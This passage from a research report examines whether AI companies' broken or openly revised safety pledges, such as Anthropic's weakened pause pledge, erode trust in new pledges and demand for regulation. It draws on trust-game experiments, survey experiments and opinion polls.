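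Gallagher accepts that the pressure was real but draws the opposite conclusion, that companies should not write the rules by which others judge them. She notes that the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. She also objects to how Anthropic prepared for SB 53, a California law that requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner document to satisfy it. This left its detailed policy voluntary, so the company could rewrite that policy without breaking the law.

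Whether the rewriting broke a promise depends first on what Anthropic had promised. If it had promised only to follow whatever policy was current, an announced revision is no breach. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) support this reading, because they allow a signatory to change its approach if it explains the change publicly, and Anthropic did give reasons. But if this permission also covers the Seoul promise to hold back models above a company's risk thresholds, the company has promised very little.

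On another reading, Anthropic had told the public that it would pause under certain conditions, whatever its rivals did. The pledge was valuable because it was meant to hold under competitive pressure, but that pressure led the company to withdraw it. Anyone who had relied on the pledge, such as a legislator who considered a law less urgent because of it, lost the same protection as if Anthropic had broken it. Even so, Gallagher accuses Anthropic of changing its rules and xAI of ignoring its own. On her account, the pause pledge is a failed commitment but not a breach, because Anthropic weakened it before it applied.

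Openly revising a pledge should also affect trust differently from breaking it. Take the citizen from the earlier example, who gave a company a 0.7 probability of being a "keeper". Suppose that when a pledge becomes too hard to keep, keepers openly rewrite it 30% of the time, while "shirkers" do so only 15% of the time because they prefer to break it quietly. After a revision, she should raise her estimate that the company is a keeper to 0.82. She may still expect less from the next pause pledge, whoever makes it, because a company she believes to be honest has just found one too hard to keep. If shirkers came to announce their revisions as often as keepers do, a revision would no longer raise her estimate.

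By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute observes that each statement depends on several well-funded companies in different countries, including the United States and China, stopping at once on verifiable terms. No company offered to stop first or defined what would start or end a pause, so promises this conditional would be hard to break and equally hard for outsiders to rely on.

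### What the companies kept

Companies have also kept some of their promises. In the study by Wang and colleagues, at least one company earned full marks on six of the eight White House commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic both tested their models in every area of risk the pledge listed and signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models before release. Anthropic also maintains a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the steps it has taken, a practice Wang and colleagues recommend to other companies.

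After the Seoul summit, the number of companies with a safety framework tripled in eight months. METR, a research organisation that promoted such frameworks, keeps a running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which includes firms as different as Amazon, Naver and G42. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* notes that Anthropic and G42 went further and promised to pay outsiders to review whether they follow their frameworks. Some later changes also strengthened companies' safety efforts. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and models used inside the company, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's ranking after it published a fuller framework and widened its testing.

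AI companies, at least the large ones near the frontier, have mostly kept their promises to publish reports and frameworks, test their models and join initiatives. Companies have done worse on promises to let outsiders check their work, and several have withdrawn their promises to pause. This record gives good reason to expect a company to publish a report or framework it has pledged, but much less reason to expect it to pause as pledged.

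### How visible the failures were

Few people are likely to know the record in that detail, but the general press covered parts of it. Axios put the weakened pause pledges in a headline in July 2026, and Kaplan gave TIME his reasons for Anthropic's change. The Guardian, the Economist and Bloomberg covered an earlier edition of the index, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), published in Fortune, covered the December 2025 edition.

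Fortune reported in its headline that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had received some of the worst possible grades. Someone who read only the headline would have learned that these companies seem careless, without learning of any broken promise. The xAI case is closer to a clear breach than most, but readers can see the problem only if they know what the MASK test measures and what limit the company had set a week earlier. Many people may therefore distrust AI companies on safety without being able to name a failed commitment.

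## Laboratory games in which promises are broken

In a laboratory, researchers can show people exactly who broke which promise and measure how they respond. Many of these experiments use the trust game. *Whatever you say, your reputation precedes you* (Bracht and Feltovich, 2009) describes a simple version in which an investor either keeps 2 points or hands them to an allocator, which turns them into 8. The allocator then either splits the 8 points equally, leaving the investor with 4, or keeps them all, leaving the investor with nothing. A government that accepts a safety pledge instead of passing a law is in a similar position to the investor, since it has to act before it knows whether the company will keep its word.

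Bracht and Feltovich had 240 people, mostly students in London and Exeter, play this game for 15 rounds with changing partners. From the sixth round, some investors first received a message in which the allocator announced a choice. Others saw what the allocator had done the last time somebody trusted him, and some got both. Seeing a single past choice raised cooperation substantially, while the messages had little effect. But the messages said only "Keep" or "Split", and Bracht and Feltovich point to earlier experiments in which face-to-face talk helped much more. An AI pledge has more content than one word but is just as easy to make.

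People may also react to a conflict between someone's words and past deeds. In *Words, Deeds, and Lies*, Duffy and Feltovich (2006) let some players see both what their partner had told his previous partner and what he had then done, so they could tell whether he had lied. They found that giving players several signals improved results when the signals all pointed to the same action and worsened them when they conflicted. A promise to cooperate from someone who has just refused to cooperate gives conflicting signals, as does a new safety pledge from a company known to have broken its last one.

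### The Heidelberg experiment

Goeschl and Soldà (2023), in *(Un)Trustworthy Pledges and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, studied a setting closer to AI pledges, in which people repeatedly make public promises that nobody enforces. They had climate policy in mind, where countries announce their own emission cuts. The analysis covers 795 US residents who took part online.

Goeschl and Soldà first measured whether people kept their promises. One player could take a safe 20 cents or rely on a partner. The partner could take 100 cents and leave the first player 10, or take 50 and give the first player a five-in-six chance of 100. Before either chose, the partner could promise to pick the generous option. Of the 228 partners who made this promise, 167 kept it and 61 broke it.

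Each promise-maker then joined two people from the trusting side of the first game whom he had not met during that game. The three shared a pool of 60 tokens for five rounds, and each could take up to 20 tokens per round. A token paid 10 cents to the person who took it, or 5 cents to every member if it was left in the pool. If all three took nothing, each earned 300 cents, and if all took the maximum, each earned 200. In every round they announced how much they intended to take, saw each other's announcements and then decided how much to take.

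In some groups, the other two members saw on screen whether the promise-maker had kept his promise in the first game. In the rest, they got no information about it. The table shows the average number of tokens these two members took, so lower numbers mean more cooperation.

| Promise in the first game | Did the others know? | Round 1 | Average of five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | no | 12.29 | 14.24 |
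| Kept | yes | 10.16 | 11.84 |
| Broken | no | 14.89 | 15.69 |
| Broken | yes | 14.56 | 16.49 |

Learning that the promise-maker had kept his word led the others to take 2.4 fewer tokens per round, a difference that just reaches statistical significance. When they learned that he had broken it, they took 0.8 more, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The broken promise therefore reduced cooperation only in comparison with a kept one. People who knew of a breach took 4.65 tokens more per round than people who knew of a kept promise, but about as many as people who knew nothing. If audiences treat AI companies the same way, a company that breaks a pledge loses the advantage of a good record but gets no less cooperation than a company people know nothing about. The journal version, Goeschl and Soldà's *(Un)Trustworthy pledges and cooperation in social dilemmas* (2024), concludes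 that only trustworthy pledgers can increase cooperation by pledging.

A good record seemed to help partly through the pledges. When the promise-maker pledged to take a given number of tokens, the others took fewer if they knew he had kept his earlier promise. Goeschl and Soldà infer that the others found his pledge more credible. But the regression behind this result has no separate term for a good record, so it can't show whether people believed the pledge more or were more generous towards someone they thought decent.

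### Why the bad news changed so little

Goeschl and Soldà explain the asymmetry by saying that many people cooperate as long as others do, and withdraw only when a partner lets them down in the present game. In the early rounds, promise-breakers' pledges were about as accurate as those of promise-keepers, but in the last two rounds promise-breakers took 4.1 tokens more than they had announced, compared with 1.9 for promise-keepers. An AI company with a poor record might similarly get the benefit of the doubt while its new pledge requires little sacrifice.

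The participants may also have expected little from a stranger. Those who knew nothing about the stranger already took around 15 of their 20 tokens, and as in the reputation model, someone who half expects a breach learns little from it. This would also explain why good news had more effect.

The game gave players another reason not to react. A player who took more tokens to protect himself from the promise-breaker also hurt the third member of the group, who had done nothing wrong. Someone who stops believing an AI company's pledge does not harm bystanders in this way, although a regulator who abandons an industry-wide agreement because of one company might.

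The asymmetry may not be real, however. Only 26 groups knew they had a promise-breaker among them. Given the standard error that Goeschl and Soldà report, the bad news could plausibly have led to anything from 2 fewer tokens taken to almost 4 more. That range includes a loss of cooperation larger than the gain from good news.

Another reason for caution is that chance differences between groups may be as large as the effects in question. In the first round, among groups that knew nothing about the earlier promise, those with a promise-keeper took 2.6 fewer tokens than those with a promise-breaker, although they had seen only that person's announcement. Adjusting for the announcement reduces the gap only to 2.2 tokens, about the size of the effect of good news. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that a kept promise does more good than a broken one, but only weak evidence that a broken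 promise does no harm.

### A new promise after a lie

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, tested more directly whether a broken promise weakens the next one. Their 262 participants received $6 in each of seven rounds and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner decided how much to return.

The partner was following a script that returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round. Participants saw his choice each round, even if they had kept their money. Before the first two rounds, half of them received false promises that he would return $12. Before the third round, some participants received a new promise that he would return $9 every time, some an apology, some both and some neither.

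Everyone thus saw the same bad conduct followed by the same good conduct, but only half had been lied to. The table gives the estimated change, in percentage points, in the share of participants who passed the money. The two middle columns show the effect of the new promise, and the last shows the effect of the lie when no promise or apology followed it.

| Round | New promise, no earlier lie | New promise after a lie | Earlier lie, no new message |
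|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +58 | +7 | 0 |
| 4 | +35 | +12 | −15 |
| 5 | +15 | +11 | −30 |
| 6 | +7 | +10 | −36 |

In the third round, the new promise persuaded most people who had experienced only bad conduct, but it had almost no effect on people who had also heard a false promise before. This is the clearest laboratory evidence that a failed commitment reduces receptivity to a new one, because the new promise was worded identically for both groups, which differed only in whether they had been lied to earlier.

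By the sixth round, the promise made little difference even to people who had not been deceived, because the partner's good conduct had restored their trust with or without it. Good conduct restored much less trust among people who had been deceived and received no further message. Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust after deception "never fully recovers", but they observed only four rounds of recovery before the announced final one and projected the long-run figure from their model.

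The apology did not significantly affect trust, either immediately or later. It expressed regret and admitted fault but offered no explanation, compensation or assurance about the future. Schweitzer and colleagues point out that the more successful apology in the study by Kim, Ferrin and colleagues included a statement that the offence would not happen again. If an AI company apologises for a late safety report, the commitment it makes with the apology may matter more than the regret it expresses.

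Deception still lowered ratings of the partner's trustworthiness after the last round. Participants who had been deceived, and had then seen the partner keep a new promise five times in a row, rated him 2.65 on a seven-point scale. Those who had experienced the same bad conduct but never received a promise rated him 3.48.

Some of the deceived participants' later reluctance may come from losing money rather than from the lie itself. The false promises raised the share of participants who passed the money in the second round by 35 percentage points, so deceived participants lost money more often. But people who act on an AI pledge, such as a legislator who shelves a bill because of it, also lose more when it fails.

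The breach had a large effect in the experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues and no detectable effect in the Heidelberg experiment, probably because of who had suffered it. Schweitzer and colleagues studied people whose partner had already lied to them about the same decision. The Heidelberg participants read that someone had broken a promise to a stranger in a different game. Most of the public also learns of broken AI pledges second-hand, while officials who negotiated a commitment, or employees who worked on it, are closer to the participants who were lied to.

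The partner's $12 promises were also lies, and no change of circumstances excused them. They are much more like an AI company breaking a clear promise than one openly revising its safety framework.

### When people know only the group

In the experiments described so far, players knew who had broken the promise. In *Sustaining Group Reputation*, players met new partners at random in a trust game and knew only each partner's group. In some versions, players learned about group members' behavior in earlier exchanges, and in some, they could punish members of their own group.

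When players shared this information, a group's past bad behaviour reduced the gains from its later exchanges and good behaviour increased them, even though the individuals who met were not necessarily responsible for that behaviour. One member's breach can therefore reduce the gains from other members' exchanges.

This danger is probably smaller for the largest AI companies than it was in the experiment, because the players could not tell one member of a group from another. Anyone who can tell OpenAI from Anthropic can judge each by its own conduct. The result applies better to small developers that the public doesn't know, or to people who think of AI companies as a single group.

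The threat of punishment within the group alone discouraged bad behaviour. Signatories of an AI pledge could in principle adopt a similar rule, such as expelling a company that ignores its safety framework. Neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul ones gave signatories this power.

### How far the games carry over

The stakes were small. Participants in the Heidelberg experiment earned $3.61 on average, and those in *Promises and lies* could lose at most $6 by trusting their partner. This could bias the results in either direction. People might be more careful when more depends on a promise, but a citizen who misjudges an AI pledge suffers no immediate personal loss, so she has even less reason to think about it than a player with a few dollars at risk.

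The partners were also anonymous individuals. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that violations in established relationships would do more damage than those in their experiment, and that a second violation after trust has recovered might hurt far more than the first. AI companies differ from the partners in both respects, since the same few companies keep making new pledges and some have disappointed people more than once.

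In the games, the experimenters told participants whether a player had kept a promise, whereas even specialists disagree about what AI companies have done. Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge that the design of *Promises and lies* also made trust easier to repair, because participants saw their partner's good conduct even when they refused to rely on him. People who stop paying attention to an AI company's pledges will miss any later improvement, and even those who keep watching may be unable to check promises about security.

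Uncertainty can also change how people make and keep promises. *Promises, image concerns, and excuses* (2025), an experiment at the University of Passau, found that people mostly kept their promises when they could not deny responsibility for a breach, and contrasted this with situations that offered them a plausible excuse. AI companies often have such an excuse, such as an unexpected cost.

*Making and breaking promises* (Koch and Lange, 2026) studied a game modelled on the Paris climate agreement, in which people pledged contributions to a common project before they knew what contributing would cost. Adding a review of the pledges led people to promise more, but not necessarily to cooperate more later. If companies at AI summits respond in the same way, reviews without penalties could produce more ambitious pledges and therefore more failed ones.

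None of the games let players hold a partner to an enforceable rule. Players who distrusted a partner could only refuse to rely on him and give up the possible gain, so the results can't show whether broken promises increase demand for binding rules. The results may also understate how readily people would reject a new pledge if they had an enforceable alternative. Such an alternative might not restore trust in the companies, however. Schweitzer and colleagues cite an experiment by Malhotra and Murnighan in which binding contracts hindered the growth of trust because people credited the contract rather than the partner for the partner's good conduct.

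## Survey experiments on hollow or broken pledges

Researchers use survey experiments to ask citizens whether they want a law when they stop trusting a partner. Players in the laboratory games did not have that option.

### Pledges that lower the demand for law

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether firms can head off strict environmental rules by restraining themselves a little. They described voluntary environmental programmes to three groups that often press for regulation: voters, government officials, and activists reached with help from the conservation group Audubon. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stringent rules, even the officials and activists, who might have been expected to be more sceptical.

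The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. An earlier version of the study, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), found an effect only when nearly all companies took part. Based on either result, an AI pledge that major developers refuse to sign should do less to reduce demands for legislation. The White House accord of September 2026, which Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, is one such pledge.

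The cheapest strategy for firms is therefore to promise little, but jointly. No company loses ground to a rival, and all are protected from political pressure. Kolcava asked whether this protection survives when someone publicly exposes how little the firms are offering.

### The Swiss greenwashing experiment

In late 2019, Kolcava surveyed 2,112 Swiss citizens of voting age, a sample that matched the electorate in age, gender, education and region. Half read about retailers and disposable plastic, and half about car importers and the emissions of the cars they sell. Everyone learned that parliament was debating whether to legislate or rely on voluntary measures, and that effective measures would bring consumers some cost or inconvenience.

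The participants then read one of three texts. One group of 702 read a neutral explanation of how members of parliament propose legislation. Another 711 read what the industry had promised. Retailers said they would cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes by the end of 2020, almost 5% of Swiss households' plastic waste. Car traders said that by the same date one new car in ten would be electric or a plug-in hybrid.

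The remaining 699 people read the same promises and then what looked like a magazine article accusing the industry of greenwashing (making its business look greener than it is). The article on retailers argued that disposable paper products were no better for the environment than plastic ones. The article on cars pointed out that emissions from new cars had risen because so many buyers chose four-wheel drive. Both warned that companies' green claims are often "a bold lie".

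The table uses figures from Kolcava's *Online Appendix for 'Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation'*. It gives the neutral group's average answer on a scale from 1 to 7, and how much the other two groups' averages differed from it. Only differences of 0.2 points or more are statistically significant.

| Question | Neutral text | Promise only | Promise and accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
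| How committed are the firms? | 3.62 | +0.22 | −0.35 |
| Do their voluntary measures substantially reduce the harm? | 4.06 | −0.04 | −0.68 |
| Is protecting the environment against their economic interest? | 4.05 | −0.10 | +0.48 |
| Should a law require firms to report on their progress? | 4.89 | −0.12 | +0.04 |
| Should a law drastically reduce use of the product? | 4.42 | +0.01 | +0.05 |

The accusation clearly made people think the voluntary measures were less effective. Those who had read both the promise and the accusation rated the measures lower than those who had read neither. In the Heidelberg game, by contrast, players treated a known promise-breaker about as well as a stranger.

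Support for binding rules hardly changed. Support for a law to cut use of the product rose by an estimated 0.05 points, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.14 to a rise of 0.25, so a large increase is unlikely. Support for mandatory reporting was 0.16 points higher for accused firms than for firms whose promise went unchallenged, but this difference is significant only at the lenient 10% level. Most of the gap arose because people who read only the promise supported reporting slightly less than the neutral group did. If the effect is real, the accusation mainly cancelled a small drop in support caused by the promise.

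The promise alone did not reduce support for laws to cut use of the product, unlike the programmes that Malhotra and colleagues studied. It persuaded people that the firms were more committed but not that their measures worked, and Kolcava's model depends on that second belief. AI companies could face the same reaction if people accept that they are trying to make their models safe but doubt that they know how.

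### Why distrust did not become demand for law

Kolcava suspects a ceiling effect in the retail case. Support for legislating against disposable products was already high before anyone read an accusation, so it had little room to rise. Initial demand for regulating car importers was lower, and support for mandatory reporting was 0.27 points higher among people who read the accusation than among those who read only the promise, a difference significant at the 5% level. People who read the accusation also expected regulation to cost consumers less, as the model predicts when firms seem to have done little so far.

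Retail customers may also have blamed themselves. After the accusation against retailers, people agreed more strongly, by 0.42 points, that consumers, not retailers, were responsible for reducing disposable products. Someone who thinks shoppers should solve the problem has less reason to want a law. Self-blame is less likely to hold back demand for AI regulation, because consumers can't protect a company's model weights from theft by switching chatbots. Kolcava recommends repeating the experiment in industries where consumers have less control over the harm.

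The effects also differed by political orientation and environmental concern. Among people on the left and those most concerned about the environment, the promise alone lowered support for government intervention. The accusation raised it again, but not above the neutral group's level. People on the right and those less concerned about the environment did not respond to the promise this way, and after the accusation their support for regulation rose above the neutral group's level, significantly in some comparisons. Kolcava's explanation is that the accusation was news to people who had thought well of firms, while the others already suspected greenwashing.

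If this pattern held for AI, a broken pledge would change the minds of people who had opposed regulation because they trusted the companies. Among people who already wanted regulation, it would only undo any calming effect the pledge had. The evidence for this pattern is weaker than for the main results, because Kolcava could not assign people's politics at random and the political groups differ in many other ways.

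The wording of the questions may matter too. Kolcava asked whether legislation should "drastically" reduce the use of disposable products or of petrol and diesel cars. A person who has lost faith in voluntary measures might want a moderate law and still answer no. Most AI laws under discussion are closer to his reporting question, since they would make companies publish information or submit to audits. The experiment also could not reliably detect a small change. With about 700 people in each group, it had a good chance of detecting an effect on support for reporting only if the true effect was at least about 0.27 points.

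A more basic limit is that neither industry in the experiment had broken its promise. Both had until the end of 2020 to meet their pledges, and Kolcava finished his survey in December 2019. The articles accused them of exaggerating what their promises would achieve. Car traders, for example, could have kept their promise to sell one plug-in car for every nine others while total emissions from new cars rose. The results are therefore mainly relevant to a familiar criticism of AI safety frameworks, that a company can follow its framework fully and still release a dangerous model. They are less relevant to a case such as xAI's, in which a company exceeded its own numerical limit.

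People may react more strongly to a documented breach than to an accusation, because a breach on record is harder to dismiss as one journalist's opinion. But they may blame only the company that broke its word and not change their view of voluntary action, in which case demand for law would change even less.

### New promises from a country that broke old ones

Kolcava also did not offer his participants a new promise, but Schweinberger did in *How promise breaking in trade rhetoric shapes attitudes toward bilateral US-China trade cooperation* (2022). In November 2020, Schweinberger surveyed 4,181 people in the United States and China about a trade agreement that their government was considering.

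Some participants read that the other country had a history of keeping its trade promises, some read that it had a history of breaking them, and some read nothing about its past. In every version, the country had recently pledged to honour the new agreement. Schweinberger also varied whether the country was called an ally, called an adversary, named (China for Americans, the United States for Chinese participants) or left unidentified. Participants then rated their support for signing on a scale from −3 to +3.

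Americans who read nothing about the past mildly supported an agreement with China, at about 1.1 points, while those who read that China had broken its promises were indifferent, at about −0.1. Support for an agreement with allies fell by about as much, from about 1.6 to 0.4. Participants in both countries also rated a promise-breaker as less trustworthy. The effect on support was similar whether or not participants generally trusted others.

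Of the surveys, this one comes closest to the question about AI pledges, because all participants read the same new promise and only the record behind it varied. The result suggests that a record of broken promises considerably reduces receptivity. But participants were told of a whole history of broken promises, presented as fact and not disputed by any accused party. News about AI pledges usually concerns a single clause of one company's pledge and includes the company's explanation.

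Schweinberger also found that broken promises reduced support by more than kept promises raised it, especially in the United States. Goeschl and Soldà found the opposite in their Heidelberg experiment, where only good news had a detectable effect. The reputation model could reconcile these results. Schweinberger's participants were fairly favourable towards a new agreement when they knew nothing about the partner's past, so bad news could lower their opinion more than it could for the Heidelberg players, who expected little from a stranger. If so, the reaction to a broken AI pledge would depend on how much people expected of the companies beforehand.

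In a further experiment, Schweinberger asked participants to choose between two proposed agreements whose details she varied at random. These details included the partner's record of keeping promises on trade, military affairs, human rights, the environment and culture. The table shows how often Americans chose a proposal when the partner had kept or broken its promises in each area. Choosing at random would give 50%.

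| Area of earlier promises | Kept | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | 58% | 44% |
| Military affairs | 55% | 45% |
| Human rights | 54% | 45% |
| Environment, culture | no significant effect | no significant effect |

Chinese participants reacted more strongly than Americans to the trade record (63% against 38%) and about as strongly to the records on military affairs and human rights. The records on the environment and culture had smaller but statistically significant effects in China.

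Distrust spread from one kind of promise to another, but not to every kind. Downs and Jones's theory of several reputations predicts that the trade record should matter most for a trade agreement, which it did. Their theory fits less well with the large effect of human rights promises, which are not obviously hard to keep for the same reasons as trade promises. Schweinberger suggests that people consider military affairs and human rights more important than the environment and culture. If that is right, an AI company would lose credibility on a wide range of commitments if it broke a promise to hold back a dangerous model, but might lose very little if it neglected a promise to teach the public about AI.

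Schweinberger studied agreements between countries, so her findings may not apply to companies, and some participants may have rejected the agreement to punish the other country. In her main experiment, every participant was also told that the other country had made a new pledge. Without a comparison group that was told of no pledge, she can show that a bad record lowers support for an agreement that comes with a pledge, but not whether it makes the pledge itself less persuasive.

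### Officials who expect their own side to default

People who sign commitments also have to consider whether they can keep them. In *No False Promises*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2017) put this problem to 95 members of the American policy elite, including former members of Congress, trade negotiators, business executives and leaders of interest groups, with an average of 22 years of relevant experience.

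Each participant read about a trade agreement and estimated the chance that they would sign it, choosing one of five bands from 0–20% to 81–100%. Some were randomly assigned an agreement with an independent mechanism that promptly punished violators, while the rest read about one with no formal penalties. Participants then learned there was a 50% chance that the United States would fail to meet its obligations, and gave a new estimate. Their estimates fell by an average of 0.74 of a band, or about 15 percentage points.

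Formal penalties made little difference, as the fall was only about 3 percentage points larger when the agreement had them, well within the margin of error. Hafner-Burton and colleagues think the participants worried about their country's reputation or about informal retaliation. In support of this, more patient participants, who care more about distant consequences, were more reluctant to risk a false promise. However, the researchers had reminded everyone that a default could damage the country's credibility, and people who know researchers are watching may not want to look dishonest.

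This study concerns officials who make promises, not how they react to someone else's broken ones, so in the AI case it applies best to company executives. If executives think like these officials, a company that has struggled to keep one safety pledge should hesitate to make another, even one without penalties. Yet five companies with patchy records on the 2023 commitments signed the White House accord in 2026. They may have been confident of keeping it, or thought its terms were loose enough to make a breach unlikely. The experiment also used a large, explicit risk of default (50%), and few companies are likely to hear such a figure from their own staff before signing.

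The penalties in Hafner-Burton and colleagues' experiment would also have fallen on the participants' own country, so the officials' indifference to them doesn't indicate how they would judge an AI company's pledge. A regulator who doubts that a company will keep its pledge has good reason to care whether an auditor or a court can hold the company to it.

### When one AI system fails

Only one of these studies concerns AI, and it deals with faulty systems, not broken promises. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants on how people respond when a government's AI system makes a mistake. It cites real cases, such as a Michigan system that wrongly charged tens of thousands of residents with fraud. Some participants learned that an AI system had failed, and others that a human official had. The first group was more inclined to expect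 failure from a different system than the second was to expect it from a different official.

Longoni and colleagues explain this by our tendency to see differences among people like ourselves but to think that members of other groups are all alike. The researchers asked 300 people to rate how far various agents belonged to the same group as themselves. Human officials scored 5.34 on a seven-point scale and algorithms scored 1.86. Government agencies buy their systems from different suppliers or build their own, so a fault in one system is weak evidence about another. People generalise anyway, and the researchers warn that this may make them less willing to apply for public services.

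An AI company's promise comes from its managers, not from its models, so distrust after a broken promise need not spread in the same way. It would spread between companies only if people also lump AI developers together as outsiders. Many may well do so, but the experiments did not test this.

The finding bears more directly on the hacking incidents of 2026. People who hear about one such incident may think less of all AI systems, and then of every pledge to make them safe, without believing that anyone has broken a promise.

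People may also blame a company less when its software causes the harm. Longoni and colleagues cite research by Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi on brand scandals, in which people responded less negatively to a harmful error by an algorithm than to one by a person. A company that blames an incident on its model might therefore protect its reputation while adding to distrust of AI models in general. That excuse would be harder to use for a broken pledge, since people decide whether to publish a report or delay a release.

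### The missing experiment on AI pledges

As of 2026, no known experiment has shown people a broken AI safety pledge and then asked them about a new one. The studies above contain most of the elements such an experiment would need. Schweinberger combined a record of broken promises with a new pledge, Kolcava measured belief in voluntary action separately from demand for law, and Malhotra and colleagues asked voters, activists and officials about the same subject.

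The core of the experiment would be four groups. Two would read that an AI company had broken a safety pledge, and two would read an equally long and worrying text about the company that did not mention a breach. Within each pair, one group would then read a new pledge, say to test the next model for dangerous abilities before release, and the other would read only that the company planned to release a model. Everyone would estimate the chance that the company would carry out the tests. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

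| | No new pledge | New pledge | What the pledge adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No breach described | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| Breach described | 20% | 30% | 10 points |

A study that included only the groups with a new pledge would find that the breach lowered expectations by 30 points. Comparing all four groups shows that 10 of those points reflect a lower opinion of the company in general, which would have appeared without any new pledge. The other 20 points are the reduction in how much the new pledge raises expectations. Schweitzer and colleagues used this kind of comparison in their trust game.

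Further groups could read about other kinds of failure. Real cases exist for most of them, such as xAI's release of a model above its own limit or Anthropic's open revision of its pause pledge. But a researcher comparing reactions to those two cases could not tell whether people were responding to the type of failure or to the company. An invented company, labelled as such, avoids this problem because it can break its pledge in one version, rewrite it in another and keep it in a third. A real company would make the text more believable, but many participants would already have opinions about it. Schweinberger faced a similar choice and used both named and unnamed countries.

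The new commitment should also vary, with some participants reading about a pledge alone and others about the same pledge with an independent audit. If real people, like the invented citizen in the earlier example, lost much less faith in an audited pledge than in an unaudited one, a history of failure would make them more selective but not hostile to every new safeguard. To measure spillover, the researcher could have a different company make the new pledge.

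The researcher should measure demand for law as well as belief and support. The question should name a specific and moderate measure, such as a mandatory audit before release, to avoid the problem with Kolcava's use of the word "drastically". It would also help to ask whether participants think the government would enforce such a law.

The main practical difficulty is sample size. Based on the spread of answers in the Swiss survey, a study would need about 90 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in belief as large as Kolcava's 0.68 points. Detecting a rise of 0.16 points in support for a law with the same probability would take about 2,200 per group. Testing whether a breach harms an unaudited pledge more than an audited one takes roughly four times as many people in total as comparing two groups, for an effect of the same size. A small study could therefore show that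 broken pledges reduce belief, yet find no effect on support for a law only because it had too few participants.

The researcher should also question the participants again weeks later, because a reaction measured minutes after reading may fade. The follow-up would show whether they still remember which company broke its word or have only become warier of AI companies in general.

There are too few officials to fill groups of this size. Hafner-Burton and colleagues needed far fewer people because they questioned each person before and after the bad news, so each served as his or her own comparison. Their design had no group that received neutral news between the two questions, so some of the change may have come from being asked again. An AI version could add such a group and recruit legislative staff and regulators who work outside AI, most of whom will not yet know the record in detail.

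## Polls on trust in AI companies and support for AI rules

Polls measure what people already think of AI companies, without giving them new information. If failed commitments had damaged the companies' standing, we might expect trust to have fallen as the failures accumulated, and the people who trust the companies least to support AI laws most strongly. Polls up to September 2026 don't clearly show either pattern.

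### Distrust and support for regulation

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, the same method Schweinberger used to study choices between trade agreements. This method randomly assigns features to each proposal, so researchers can estimate how much each feature adds to a proposal's appeal.

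Each participant compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Every proposal aimed at safety or innovation, came from government authorities or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. Participants chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

Respondents chose proposals from technology firms 2.9 percentage points less often than proposals from governments. A proposal's aim mattered much more, because respondents chose safety proposals 12.5 points more often than innovation proposals. On average, they rated firms' proposals about 4.6 and governments' about 4.7, both above the midpoint of 4, so they mildly supported even self-regulation. However, no proposal mentioned penalties, audits or whether firms had kept earlier promises.

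The preference for government was strongest in China, at 10.5 points, followed by Germany (5.7), the UK (5.2) and the US (2.8). Brazilians slightly preferred firms, and participants in India and South Africa had no significant preference. If news of broken pledges explained these differences, we would expect a larger gap in the US, where most of the companies concerned are based. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest instead that people are more open to private rules where the state is less able to govern complex technology.

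Before the experiment, participants rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" on a seven-point scale. People with high confidence in technology companies scored 0.13 points higher than people with little confidence, a difference that was not statistically significant. If distrust of companies created demand for law, people with little confidence should have scored higher. The comparison adjusts for how risky people think AI is, which could hide an effect if distrust makes people see more risk and so want more regulation. But the unadjusted correlation between trust in technology companies and support for regulation is also close to zero (0.04).

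People who distrust companies also tend to distrust the government. But trust in government was not significantly related to support for regulation either, so the result is unlikely to mean that these people have given up on both.

A better explanation may be that the question didn't say who would do the regulating. Someone who trusts companies can agree that AI needs regulation and expect the companies to provide it. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with less trust in technology companies preferred government rules more strongly, although even those with high trust slightly preferred them. Distrust may therefore affect who people want to make the rules more than whether they want rules at all, but it would still shift their preference toward binding rules.

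### Trust since the first pledges

People distrusted technology companies on AI before those companies had broken many safety pledges. In August 2023, weeks after the first White House commitments, Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 82% of American voters did not trust tech executives to regulate AI. YouGov conducted the poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation and had an interest in a high figure. Even if the true figure was well below 82%, trust was already low.

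Three pollsters have asked Americans the same questions more than once, so their results can be compared over time: Pew Research Center (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026; 5,119 adults in the latest survey), Gallup (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026) and Quinnipiac University (2026).

| Pollster | What people were asked about | Answer | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Confidence in "U.S. companies to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly" | not too much or none | 59% (August 2024) | 59% (February 2026) |
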